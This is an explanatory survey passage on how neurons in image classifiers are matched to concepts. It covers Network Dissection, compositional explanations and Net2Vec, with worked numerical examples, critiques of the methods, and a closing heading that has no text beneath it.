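# Collaborative and multimodal neurons in image classifiers

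## What it means for neurons to share a concept, or for one neuron to serve several

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "husky" or "coffee mug". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new grids of numbers from the grids before it. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the labels come out right. Nobody decides in advance what the grids should represent, so anyone who wants to know what a particular part of the network does has to find out after training.

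Researchers who try to match neurons to concepts often find that they do not correspond one to one. Several neurons in a layer may each contribute to recognising dogs, and a single neuron may contribute to recognising both dogs and cars. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, a method for matching neurons to concepts, called a group that shares one concept "collaborative neurons" and a single neuron with several concepts a "multimodal neuron". Whether a neuron fits either label depends a good deal on choices the researcher makes before examining it.

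### Neurons, activation maps and concepts

A neuron in a convolutional network is one channel of one layer. It has a small block of weights, and the network slides that block over the output of the previous layer, computing one number at each position. For neuron $k$ at position $p$ the number is

$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_{k,c,\delta}\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $x_c(p+\delta)$ is the value of neuron $c$ in the previous layer a short distance $\delta$ away, the $w$ are the weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The $\max$ turns negative sums into zero. When the number is high, researchers say that the neuron "fires" or "responds".

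A neuron's weights sometimes show plainly what it detects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the classifier InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Its weights on a simpler curve neuron in an earlier layer form a 5-by-5 grid, with strong positive values along the path of a curve and small negative values or zeros around it. The weighted sum of these inputs is large only where the earlier neuron has detected short pieces of curve along that path.

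Because the neuron applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, its output is a grid, called the activation map. A neuron that detects birds has high values at the top left of its map when there is a bird at the top left of the photograph. A layer has one such map for each neuron. The layers that Wang and colleagues examined include one with 512 neurons in the classifier VGG16 and one with 1,024 in ResNet50. The values of one neuron at all positions show where it fires, while the values of all neurons at one position form a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers describing that spot.

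A concept is a category that a person can name, such as bird, wheel or striped. Researchers usually take their concepts from labels. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train classifiers, has 1,000 categories. WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, places those categories under broader ones, such as husky under dog, dog under mammal, and mammal under animal. But people chose these labels, and a neuron may detect a regular pattern that no ordinary label describes. For example, Olah and colleagues unexpectedly found neurons that respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other, which seems to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

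The field therefore also uses the term "feature". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of methods for reverse-engineering networks, use it for any interpretable property that the network represents, whether or not it matches a predefined category. Formally, a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on every other neuron.

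### The neuron-by-concept table

Suppose somebody has scored every neuron in a layer, from 0 to 1, for how much it contributes to each concept. (How to get the scores is a separate and harder problem.) Put the neurons in rows and the concepts in columns. The numbers here are made up:

| Neuron | Dog | Bird | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
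| D | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Neurons with high entries in the same column are collaborative, and a neuron with several high entries in its row is multimodal. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B are collaborative neurons for dog, and A and C are collaborative neurons for bird. Only C passes the cut-off for car, so car has no group. A is multimodal (dog and bird), and so is C (bird and car). A neuron can be both collaborative and multimodal, as A is.

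Changing the cut-off changes these results even though the network stays the same. At a higher cut-off of 0.65, dog keeps its pair of neurons, bird has only C, car has none, and no neuron is multimodal. At a lower cut-off of 0.35, every concept has a group, and three of the four neurons are multimodal.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot show exactly how many neurons are responsible for a concept. In their main experiment, they take the ten highest-scoring neurons for each concept, which fixes the size of every group in advance. Similarly, taking the top two neurons in the made-up table would assign C and D to car, even though D's score of 0.40 may mean little.

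Listing the top ten neurons for each concept can produce multimodal neurons even if the scores are random noise. In a layer of 512 neurons, the lists for 52 concepts have 520 places, so at least one neuron must appear on two lists. In practice, far fewer lists are enough. Ten lists filled at random would have about nine overlaps on average, counting each pair of lists separately. A count of multimodal neurons is therefore weak evidence unless it comes with an estimate of how many would occur by chance.

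Comparing scores across a row is also risky because HINT trains a separate classifier for each concept. A score of 0.6 for bird may not be comparable to a score of 0.6 for car.

The table also illustrates an older argument about how networks and brains hold knowledge. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if it has one unit for each entity, and distributed if each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. A purely local layer would have one high entry in each row and column of the table, while a distributed layer would be full of collaborative and multimodal neurons. Neuroscientists nickname the local extreme the "grandmother cell", a neuron for one's grandmother and nobody else. Few of them believe in it, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has long defended a moderate version.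 In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he argues that single neurons may code for familiar categories while responding more weakly to similar ones. Allowing these weaker responses is reasonable, but it makes the two schemes hard to tell apart from recordings, because under either one many units are active for each thing and each unit is active for many things. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to Bowers, add that a representation is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. In a well-known model of reading, the unit for the letter *t* is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words. The same must hold for image classifiers, so a table full of multimodal neurons might become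 nearly local if its headings were changed from dog, bird and car to fur, beak and wheel.

### Related concepts, unrelated concepts, and one concept in several formats

HINT uses the term "multimodal" for quite different cases. In the classifier VGG-19, Wang and colleagues found that neuron 445 contributed more than any other to animal, vertebrate, mammal and carnivore, and that it also contributed to canine. These concepts are nested, so every picture of a canine is also a picture of a mammal, and the five high scores are close to a single finding. Neurons 199 and 445 both contribute to mammal and bird, which are not nested. Wang and colleagues attribute this overlap to the many ways mammals and birds look alike.

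A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*. The standard example is an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from the wider class of "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to more than one kind of picture. A neuron that fires for dog heads whether they face left or right is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because a person would say that it detects one thing. They call neurons that are not polysemantic "pure", though most later writing calls them "monosemantic". One common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

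It is often hard to tell whether two concepts are unrelated. Neuron 199 contributes to both car and bird, which Wang and colleagues present as concepts that people consider far apart. Yet when they ran their bird classifier on pictures of cars, it picked out the wheels. The scores don't show whether the neuron responds to two separate things or to one, perhaps a rounded shape common to wheels and birds' bodies, that the column headings list under two concepts.

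Plaut and McClelland treat relatedness as a matter of degree. They use "perplexity" to mean how unrelated a neuron's triggers are to one another, and they distinguish it from sparsity, the fraction of neurons that are active for any one thing. The two can vary independently. Cells in the rodent hippocampus, a brain region with very sparse activity, may fire at entirely different locations in two nearly identical environments. So finding that few neurons fire for each picture would not show that each of those neurons has a single meaning.

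The word "multimodal" has a different and better-known use. A year before HINT, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied it to neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him and the printed word "spider". An InceptionV1 neuron shown for contrast responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces. Goh and colleagues borrowed this comparison across photographs, drawings and names from neuroscience, where researchers using electrodes had found a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her name.

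In the neuron-by-concept table, a neuron of this type may have only one high entry. The table would show that it responds to photographs, drawings and words only if the Spider-Man column were split into those three formats. The name "CLIP-type multimodal neuron" distinguishes it from HINT's multimodal neurons, although one neuron can be both. Fortune (2021) reported that many CLIP neurons fired for several conceptual categories, and even the Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of spiders. Whether spider and Spider-Man count as one concept or two depends on how the table's columns are defined.

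### Correlation, read-out and use

So far, the scores in the table have meant only "contributes to". Researchers who write that a neuron "encodes" dog may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different experiments to support it.

The weakest claim is that the neuron's activity correlates with the concept, so that its values tend to be higher when there is a dog in the picture. To test this, a researcher runs many labelled pictures through the network and records the neuron's activity. The test is easy, but the result holds only for the pictures in the sample. Plaut and McClelland discuss a recording study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face among 27 and weakly to another. Its response to faces outside those 27 is unknown. They point out that to show a neuron responds to one thing only, one would have to test it on everything. A correlation may also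 come from something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a neuron that detects leashes would also tend to be more active when there is a dog in the picture.

Feature visualisation, in which a researcher adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires strongly, helps with the leash problem. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so Olah and colleagues count the technique as causal evidence. But it shows only what makes the neuron fire, not what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

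A second claim is that one can read the concept out of the activations. Here the researcher trains a small extra classifier, a probe, on the layer's output. HINT's version is

$$L(r) = \sigma(\alpha^{T} r)$$

where $r$ is the list of all the neurons' values at one position, $\alpha$ gives each neuron a weight, and $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, the confidence that the spot belongs to a dog. If the probe works on new pictures, the information is present in the layer. HINT derives its scores from classifiers of this kind. A high score therefore means that the neuron helps a classifier that the researchers added, which is some distance from showing that the network itself depends on it.

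That distance can be large. Plaut and McClelland note that the retina has all the visual information a person needs to recognise an object, but later visual areas have to transform that information before it can support recognition. Bowers, on the opposite side of the grandmother-cell dispute, accepts a similar warning about a study of face cells in monkeys: a linear classifier may decode what an animal saw from cells that do not matter for recognising it.

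The strongest claim is that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. The weights give some support for this. Olah and colleagues found that curve neurons feed later neurons for circles and spirals, where one would expect curves to be useful. Intervening is a more direct test. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that alter the network or its inputs, and testing this claim requires altering the network itself. Researchers usually do this by ablation, switching the neuron off and measuring what the classifier can no longer do. In the reading model, removing the single unit for the word *time* leaves the model unable to recognise *time* as a word.

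If neurons A and B in an image classifier both help it recognise dogs, switching off A alone may change very little, because B may make up for the loss. A researcher who tested only A would wrongly conclude that it plays no part in recognising dogs. This mistake is easiest to make with collaborative neurons, and avoiding it requires switching off groups of neurons as well as single ones.

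## Matching single neurons to labelled concepts: Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT described an automatic way to fill in a neuron-by-concept table. They compare where a neuron fires in a picture with where people have marked a concept. If the two regions overlap enough, they call the neuron a detector for that concept. Their results are the best-known evidence that single neurons stand for single concepts. The comparison measures only correlation. The same group later switched neurons off to test whether the network uses them.

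### From activation map to label

The marked pictures come from Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. Its concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to particular pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg counts as cat, leg and black. Bau and colleagues left out labels with fewer than ten example pictures and reported a total of 1,197 concepts. On average, a scene label has 38 example pictures and a colour label has 59,250.

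To test neuron $k$, they run every Broden picture through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps. They then find the level $T_k$ that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. Each neuron gets its own level, so a neuron with high values everywhere has no advantage. An activation map is much coarser than the picture, so they enlarge it to the picture's size, filling in the gaps smoothly. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$, for picture $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that has the label $c$, the score is

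$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

which is the area that mask and label share, divided by the area they cover together. The sums run over all pictures that have at least one label of the same type as $c$, such as an object label, so each neuron gets a single score for each concept.

Here is the calculation for one neuron and the concept dog, with three pictures and invented areas in pixels:

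| Picture | Neuron's mask | Dog | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 140 | 20 | 160 |

The IoU is 20/160, or 0.125. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, so this neuron easily qualifies, even though its mask missed the dog in the third picture and half of the mask covered other things.

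A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of claims that networks learn human concepts, objects that Bau and colleagues gave no reason for it and that even their best examples reach only about 0.30. The activation threshold partly explains these low scores. A mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so if dogs cover 5%, a neuron that fires only on dogs cannot score above 0.10. A mask unrelated to dogs would score below 0.005 on average, so 0.04 is well above chance for any one concept, though less impressive as the best score among 1,197 concepts. The cut-off is still lenient. If a mask and a concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, they pass when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many neurons pass but not how networks rank by number of detectors. The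 counts are therefore good enough for comparing networks, but no single count can establish how many neurons match a concept.

### How many neurons passed, and how many shared a label

AlexNet is an early and much-studied classifier. In a version trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, or about a third, matched a concept. These neurons had 40 different labels, an average of about two neurons per label.

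Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a revised procedure to VGG-16, also trained on scenes. The procedure used the top 1% of activations, and a program, rather than people, outlined the concepts. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the neurons matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and more objects and parts appear in the last.

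Networks trained to recognise scenes had neurons matching more distinct concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and detecting them separately helps. Bau and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 neurons to 768, and found neurons matching many more distinct concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048, added few. They suggest that the network may have reached its limit for separating concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts are useful for recognising scenes.

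Network Dissection gives some labels to many neurons. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, listed all the neurons labelled "bus" in one layer of each of three networks. There were 7 in VGG-16 and 17 in GoogLeNet, both trained on scenes, and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection's main statistic is the number of distinct labels, so those 25 neurons add only one to the total.

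The 25 neurons labelled "bus" may not be collaborative neurons for that concept. They all tend to fire on buses, but one might respond to rows of windows and another to large wheels, and Broden may have no better label for either. The method can also miss real collaboration. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the original study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that it will not find a group of neurons that jointly represent a concept. For example, ten neurons that each cover a small part of a dog could all fall below the cut-off, even if their combined masks covered the dog well.

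Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people the 15 pictures that most activated each neuron, with the active regions highlighted. They checked only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, that was 194 of 256 neurons, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns there.

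### Rotating the layer

Finding neurons that match concepts does not show that neurons are special, because a layer of 256 neurons also has endless weighted combinations, and perhaps most of those would match concepts equally well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had claimed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random combinations were as meaningful as single neurons. They compared the pictures that most activated a single neuron with the pictures that scored highest on a random combination of neurons. In both AlexNet and a network that read handwritten digits, the pictures in each set seemed to have something in common. They concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations, not to individual neurons. But they judged the similarities by eye, looked only at the top pictures, and reported no count.

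Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating a layer. If $r$ is the list of 256 activations at one position in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they replace it with $Qr$, where $Q$ is a random rotation in 256 dimensions. Every new "neuron" is then a mixture of the old ones. With just two neurons, $a$ for dogs and $b$ for cars, a rotation of 45 degrees gives

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

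so $a'$ responds to dogs and to cars. No information is lost, because the next layer can apply the reverse rotation and carry on exactly as before. If concepts lay in all directions equally, a rotated layer would have about as many detectors as the original.

The fully rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so the rotated layer was almost as useful for the task as the unrotated one.

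The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues comes largely from how each group measured a match. Zhou and colleagues found a random combination whose top pictures looked like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU over all of Broden was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. Almost any direction seems meaningful when judged by a few top pictures. The rotation test, which is better evidence, shows that neurons match concepts more often than random directions do, but random directions are an easy standard to beat. The test doesn't show whether a combination chosen for a concept would match it better than any single neuron. Later researchers tested this by learning such combinations.

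### Formulas in place of single labels

When a neuron passes the cut-off for several concepts, Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring one. In the neuron-by-concept table of the previous section, neuron A scored 0.90 for dog and 0.60 for bird. Network Dissection would list it as a dog detector and ignore the bird score. Its counts therefore don't show how common multimodal neurons are. One GoogLeNet neuron in the original study fires on both horses and dogs, and another on both white ellipsoids and jets, but each has one label. A neuron that divides its mask between two concepts also has a lower IoU with each, so some multimodal neurons may miss the cut-off for both and not be counted as detectors.

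Because the activation threshold is strict, a neuron's label can miss its weaker responses. Zhou and colleagues describe one neuron that fires most strongly on horses and another that fires most strongly on paintings. When they lowered the threshold, the best label for both became "brown", so whether the two neurons share a concept depends on the threshold.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a logical formula built from concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts. For each neuron, the search computes the IoU with every concept and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of the ten to further concepts, computes the IoU of every resulting formula, and again keeps the ten best, repeating this step until the formulas reach a chosen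 length. With a maximum length of one, the procedure is the same as Network Dissection.

One neuron had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and a formula of ten to 0.17. The long formula excludes football fields but lists pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, so the neuron seems to detect sports grounds in general. Across all the neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little more. Some gain is inevitable, since a search that allows longer formulas still allows the short ones. Even at an IoU of 0.099, most of the area covered by a formula or a mask is covered by only one of them.

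Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 40 of them (31%) were polysemantic. The other 88 had formulas that made sense as a whole:

- For 50 neurons, the words in the formula were related, as with various kinds of tower.
- For 28, the words were unrelated but the pictures had something visible in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
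- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Any estimate of how common polysemantic neurons are depends heavily on how the 28 neurons in the middle group are counted. Someone who read only the formulas would have added them to the 40 and reported 53% instead of 31%. The lower figure relies on two people's judgement that the pictures had something in common, and Szegedy and colleagues' experience suggests that people can make such judgements too readily.

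Using formulas also makes shared labels less common. With one concept for each neuron, a label applied to 2.61 neurons on average. "Pool table" went to 15, and it is hard to believe that a network for recognising scenes of all kinds has so many neurons for pool tables. With up to three concepts, 97% of the formulas were unique, although four neurons shared "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)". Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the neurons are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. They are probably partly right, but there are over a billion ways to choose three concepts from 1,105 in order, so even neurons with much the same function could easily get slightly different formulas.

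Mu and Andreas also showed that at least one pairing of unrelated concepts affects the network's output. A neuron that contributes to the label "clean room" also fires on ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, ResNet-18's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit didn't work on other networks, so the pairing was probably an accident of ResNet-18's training.

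### Passing neurons that make poor detectors

Gale and colleagues, who include Jeffrey Bowers from the grandmother-cell dispute, found that a neuron described as a "bus detector", for example, can't be relied on to fire for most buses, or to fire for little else.

Their clearest example of missed instances is a neuron in one of AlexNet's later, fully connected layers. Of the 60 ImageNet pictures that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. This makes it a butterfly detector under an older test, which requires more than 75% of a neuron's top pictures to show the same thing. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarch butterfly pictures, so the top 60 included fewer than 5% of them, and 72 butterfly pictures did not activate the neuron at all. A lower activation threshold catches more butterflies, but at the threshold that best separated them from everything else, over 99% of the pictures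 above it showed something else.

That neuron had passed the older test, not Network Dissection. To test neurons that had passed Network Dissection, Gale and colleagues used the 49 bus neurons in the three networks. They ran 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of them of buses, through each network. The main problem was false alarms rather than missed buses. At least 93% of the bus pictures activated each neuron to some degree, but of the 100 pictures that activated a neuron most, no more than 58 showed buses, and for several neurons none did.

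Buses made up only 0.3% of the pictures, so these results are less damning than they seem. One of the two VGG-16 neurons with the highest IoU for bus had 45 buses in its top 100, about 150 times as many as expected by chance. ImageNet also gives each picture only one label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a false alarm. Gale and colleagues accept that the neurons respond to features that are more frequent in one category than in others, and that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology. But the neurons with no buses in their top 100 are hard to call bus detectors under any definition.

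A test in the 2020 study of VGG-16 bears on this objection. One neuron had an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes in pictures of scenes, and the match held up on a different collection, ImageNet. Bau and colleagues took the neuron's highest activation in each ImageNet picture and used a simple threshold to separate two airplane categories from all the others. The balanced accuracy (the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it) was 85.6%.

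Both sides can be right about such a neuron. Suppose both shares were 85.6% and the neuron was tested on one picture from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It would probably pick out one or both of the two airplanes, along with about 144 pictures of other things. Its activity is informative about airplanes, but a network that used it alone would be wrong nearly every time it labelled a picture "airplane". The network has to combine it with other neurons to recognise airplanes well.

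### Neuron labelling in 2025 and 2026

These results date from 2013 to 2020 and come from convolutional classifiers and fixed lists of concepts. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating descriptions of neurons, points out that Network Dissection and the formula search both need pictures with outlined concepts and mainly suit convolutional neurons. Later researchers have loosened both limits.

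One line of work keeps the formulas. Mu and Andreas explained only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, whereas *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the whole range into bands and finds a formula for each. A neuron that fires strongly for one thing and moderately for another can then have two descriptions, which recovers some of what the strict threshold hid. A search that keeps only ten formulas at each step may also discard the beginning of the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem. It also speeds up the step-by-step search by first estimating each candidate's IoU and skipping those that cannot be among the formulas kept.

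The larger change is that language models now write the labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces the shift from matching outlined concepts to MILAN, which trained a small network to describe the pictures that activate a neuron, and then to methods that use existing language models or CLIP. Researchers can now call a neuron a rail detector without anyone having outlined vertical rails first. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose and revise descriptions over several rounds, without any training. It covers both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the latter of which process a picture as a sequence of patches. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives contrasting examples to a model that handles both pictures and text, to help it choose a label. It tests this on neurons in ResNet and on the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's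 activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

Free-text descriptions avoid the problem of missing labels, but a method may still keep only one label per neuron. *LINE* defines its task as assigning one description to each neuron. A description can mention both cats and cars, but a method that looks for the single best-fitting phrase may still return only "cats", much as Network Dissection did.

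## Combining neurons to recognise a concept: Net2Vec

One way to estimate how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept, such as airplanes, is to train a probe on one neuron, then on two, then on more, and measure how much it improves. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for hundreds of concepts and found that a combination usually recognises a concept better than the best single neuron. This is limited evidence for collaborative neurons, because a fitted combination has many adjustable weights and a single neuron has none, so we would expect the combination to do at least as well.

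### Earlier counts of neurons per class

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for grandmother cells in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They used cropped pictures of objects from PASCAL, a collection with 20 classes, and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each picture. They scored each neuron by average precision, which is high for cats, for example, when the neuron activates more strongly on cat pictures than on all the others. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a neuron that came close to being a grandmother cell.

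They then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 neurons, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top one, two, three and so on. The table gives the smallest set that reached 50% and 90% of the average precision obtained with all 256, for six of the classes:

| Class | Neurons for 50% | Neurons for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
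| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, the median was 10 neurons for 50% of full performance and 40 for 90%, so the number of neurons a class "needs" depends on the level of performance required. The larger figures are rough because Agrawal and colleagues tested no sizes between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100.

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied parts of objects, such as a cow's head or a bicycle's wheel. They treated each peak in a neuron's activation map as a guess at the part's location, and used a separate fitted model to correct the guess's position and size. To combine neurons, they pooled the guesses of neurons chosen by a search procedure. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet retrained to detect objects, the best single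 neuron for each of 105 parts had an average precision of 19.0 out of 100. The best pools, of about 19 neurons each, scored 24.2.

The benefit varied a lot. A pool of 34 neurons raised the score for cow heads from 24.6 to 41.7, while for people's heads the search chose a single neuron, which scored 58.2. Pooling all 256 neurons gave an average of 9.2, because irrelevant neurons added false alarms. Pooling the individually best neurons didn't help either (18.8), since they often detected the same view of a part. The neurons in a good pool complement each other; for example, some find wheels that others miss. But the scores come from the network's training pictures, and the search seems to have used those same pictures to choose its pools, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

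Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested which neurons the network uses. They set one neuron's activation map to zero and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. On average, about 9 of the 256 neurons exceeded their cut-off of two standard deviations. That count is not very informative, because about six neurons would pass the same cut-off if the changes were normally distributed noise. Switching off whole groups was more informative. The average class score, 69.2, fell by 48.6 when they switched off the nine or so neurons above the cut-off, and by 28.8 when they switched off the other 247. Each class score therefore depends heavily on a few neurons, but also on the rest.

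### How Net2Vec fits a combination

Fong and Vedaldi took their images and concepts from Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection, and split the images into training and validation sets. They kept 1,189 concepts, of which 682 are outlined in the images. Most of their results are for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but they also examined VGG16, GoogLeNet and five versions of AlexNet trained without human labels.

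The first task is segmentation, which means marking where in a picture the concept is. For concept $c$, the combination gives position $p$ the value

$$M_c(p) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(p) > T_k]\Big)$$

where $A_k(p)$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $T_k$ is its top-0.5% threshold, as in Network Dissection, and $w_k$ is its learned weight. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the neuron exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ again turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if the result is above one half, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero.

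Suppose the weights for dog are 0.9 for neuron A, 0.6 for B and −1.1 for C. Where only A and B fire, the sum is 1.5 and the position is classified as dog. Where only A and C fire, the sum is −0.2 and the position is not classified as dog. Negative weights therefore let the combination remove some of A's false positives, which A cannot do alone.

Fong and Vedaldi compared each combination with the single neuron that had the highest IoU on the training pictures, which they found using a slightly modified version of Network Dissection. They scored both on the validation pictures. For each concept, they trained and scored only on pictures that contain it, which Network Dissection does not do. A dog combination is therefore not penalised for firing on cats in pictures without dogs, and the IoU scores aren't comparable with those of Network Dissection.

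The second task is classification, which means telling whether the concept is anywhere in the picture. Here the combination uses each neuron's average activation over all $H \times W$ positions, without a threshold:

$$f_c = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_p A_k(p)\Big)$$

The constant $b$ is also learned. Training and validation both use equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept, so random guessing would be right half the time.

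To see how performance depends on the number of neurons, Fong and Vedaldi followed Agrawal and colleagues. They fitted all the weights, kept the $F$ neurons with the largest weights (ignoring the sign), and fitted new weights for those. Refitting matters because the old weights were fitted with the other neurons present. This shortcut is sensible but doesn't guarantee the best set of $F$ neurons. In the classification task, a neuron with generally low activations needs a large weight to have any effect, so the size of a weight is an imperfect guide to importance. When $F = 1$, that task uses the neuron with the largest weight in the full fit, which may not be the neuron that would do best alone.

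### How much combining neurons helps

On average, combinations of neurons did better than single neurons in every layer and on both tasks. For some colours, they did up to four times as well. The best single neuron had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs and trains, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Combinations gave recognisable masks for dogs and airplanes even in most of the pictures where they did relatively badly.

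In segmentation, combinations of neurons did at least as well as the best single neuron for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer but only 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. In classification, the figure was between 85% and 90% in all five layers. A single neuron is equivalent to a combination with every other weight at zero, so a combination can do worse only if it overfits or is poorly fitted. Fong and Vedaldi found both problems. Most failures involved concepts with few training pictures or objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. Of the 133 failures in classification in the last layer, 103 involved concepts that appeared in at most 20 training pictures.

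In classification, performance levelled off by $F = 50$ of the 256 neurons for most types of concept, and by about 15 for scenes. In segmentation, it peaked at 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

These numbers only approximate the sizes of groups of collaborative neurons. For materials and parts, segmentation got worse after the peak, even though the fit could have given the extra neurons weights of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable learning when there are more weights to fit. So a peak at 8 partly reflects how hard it is to learn weights for small or unfamiliar things. For segmentation, they also tested mostly doublings of $F$, so a peak at 16 could really be at 12 or 25.

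The peak for colours may have more to do with the area they cover than with how the network encodes them. Suppose blue covers 20% of the area of the pictures that contain it, and a neuron's mask covers 2%, all of it blue. The neuron's IoU is then only 0.10, but five such neurons with non-overlapping masks would together reach 0.50. The strict threshold could therefore make it look as though many neurons are needed to encode blue, when one neuron with a lower threshold might do nearly as well. This can't explain the gain in classification, which uses no threshold.

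The neurons that match a concept best by themselves also tend to contribute most to the combination. In the last convolutional layer, a neuron's own IoU correlated significantly with its weight (counting negative weights as zero) for 82% of the segmentation concepts.

### What the held-out pictures settle

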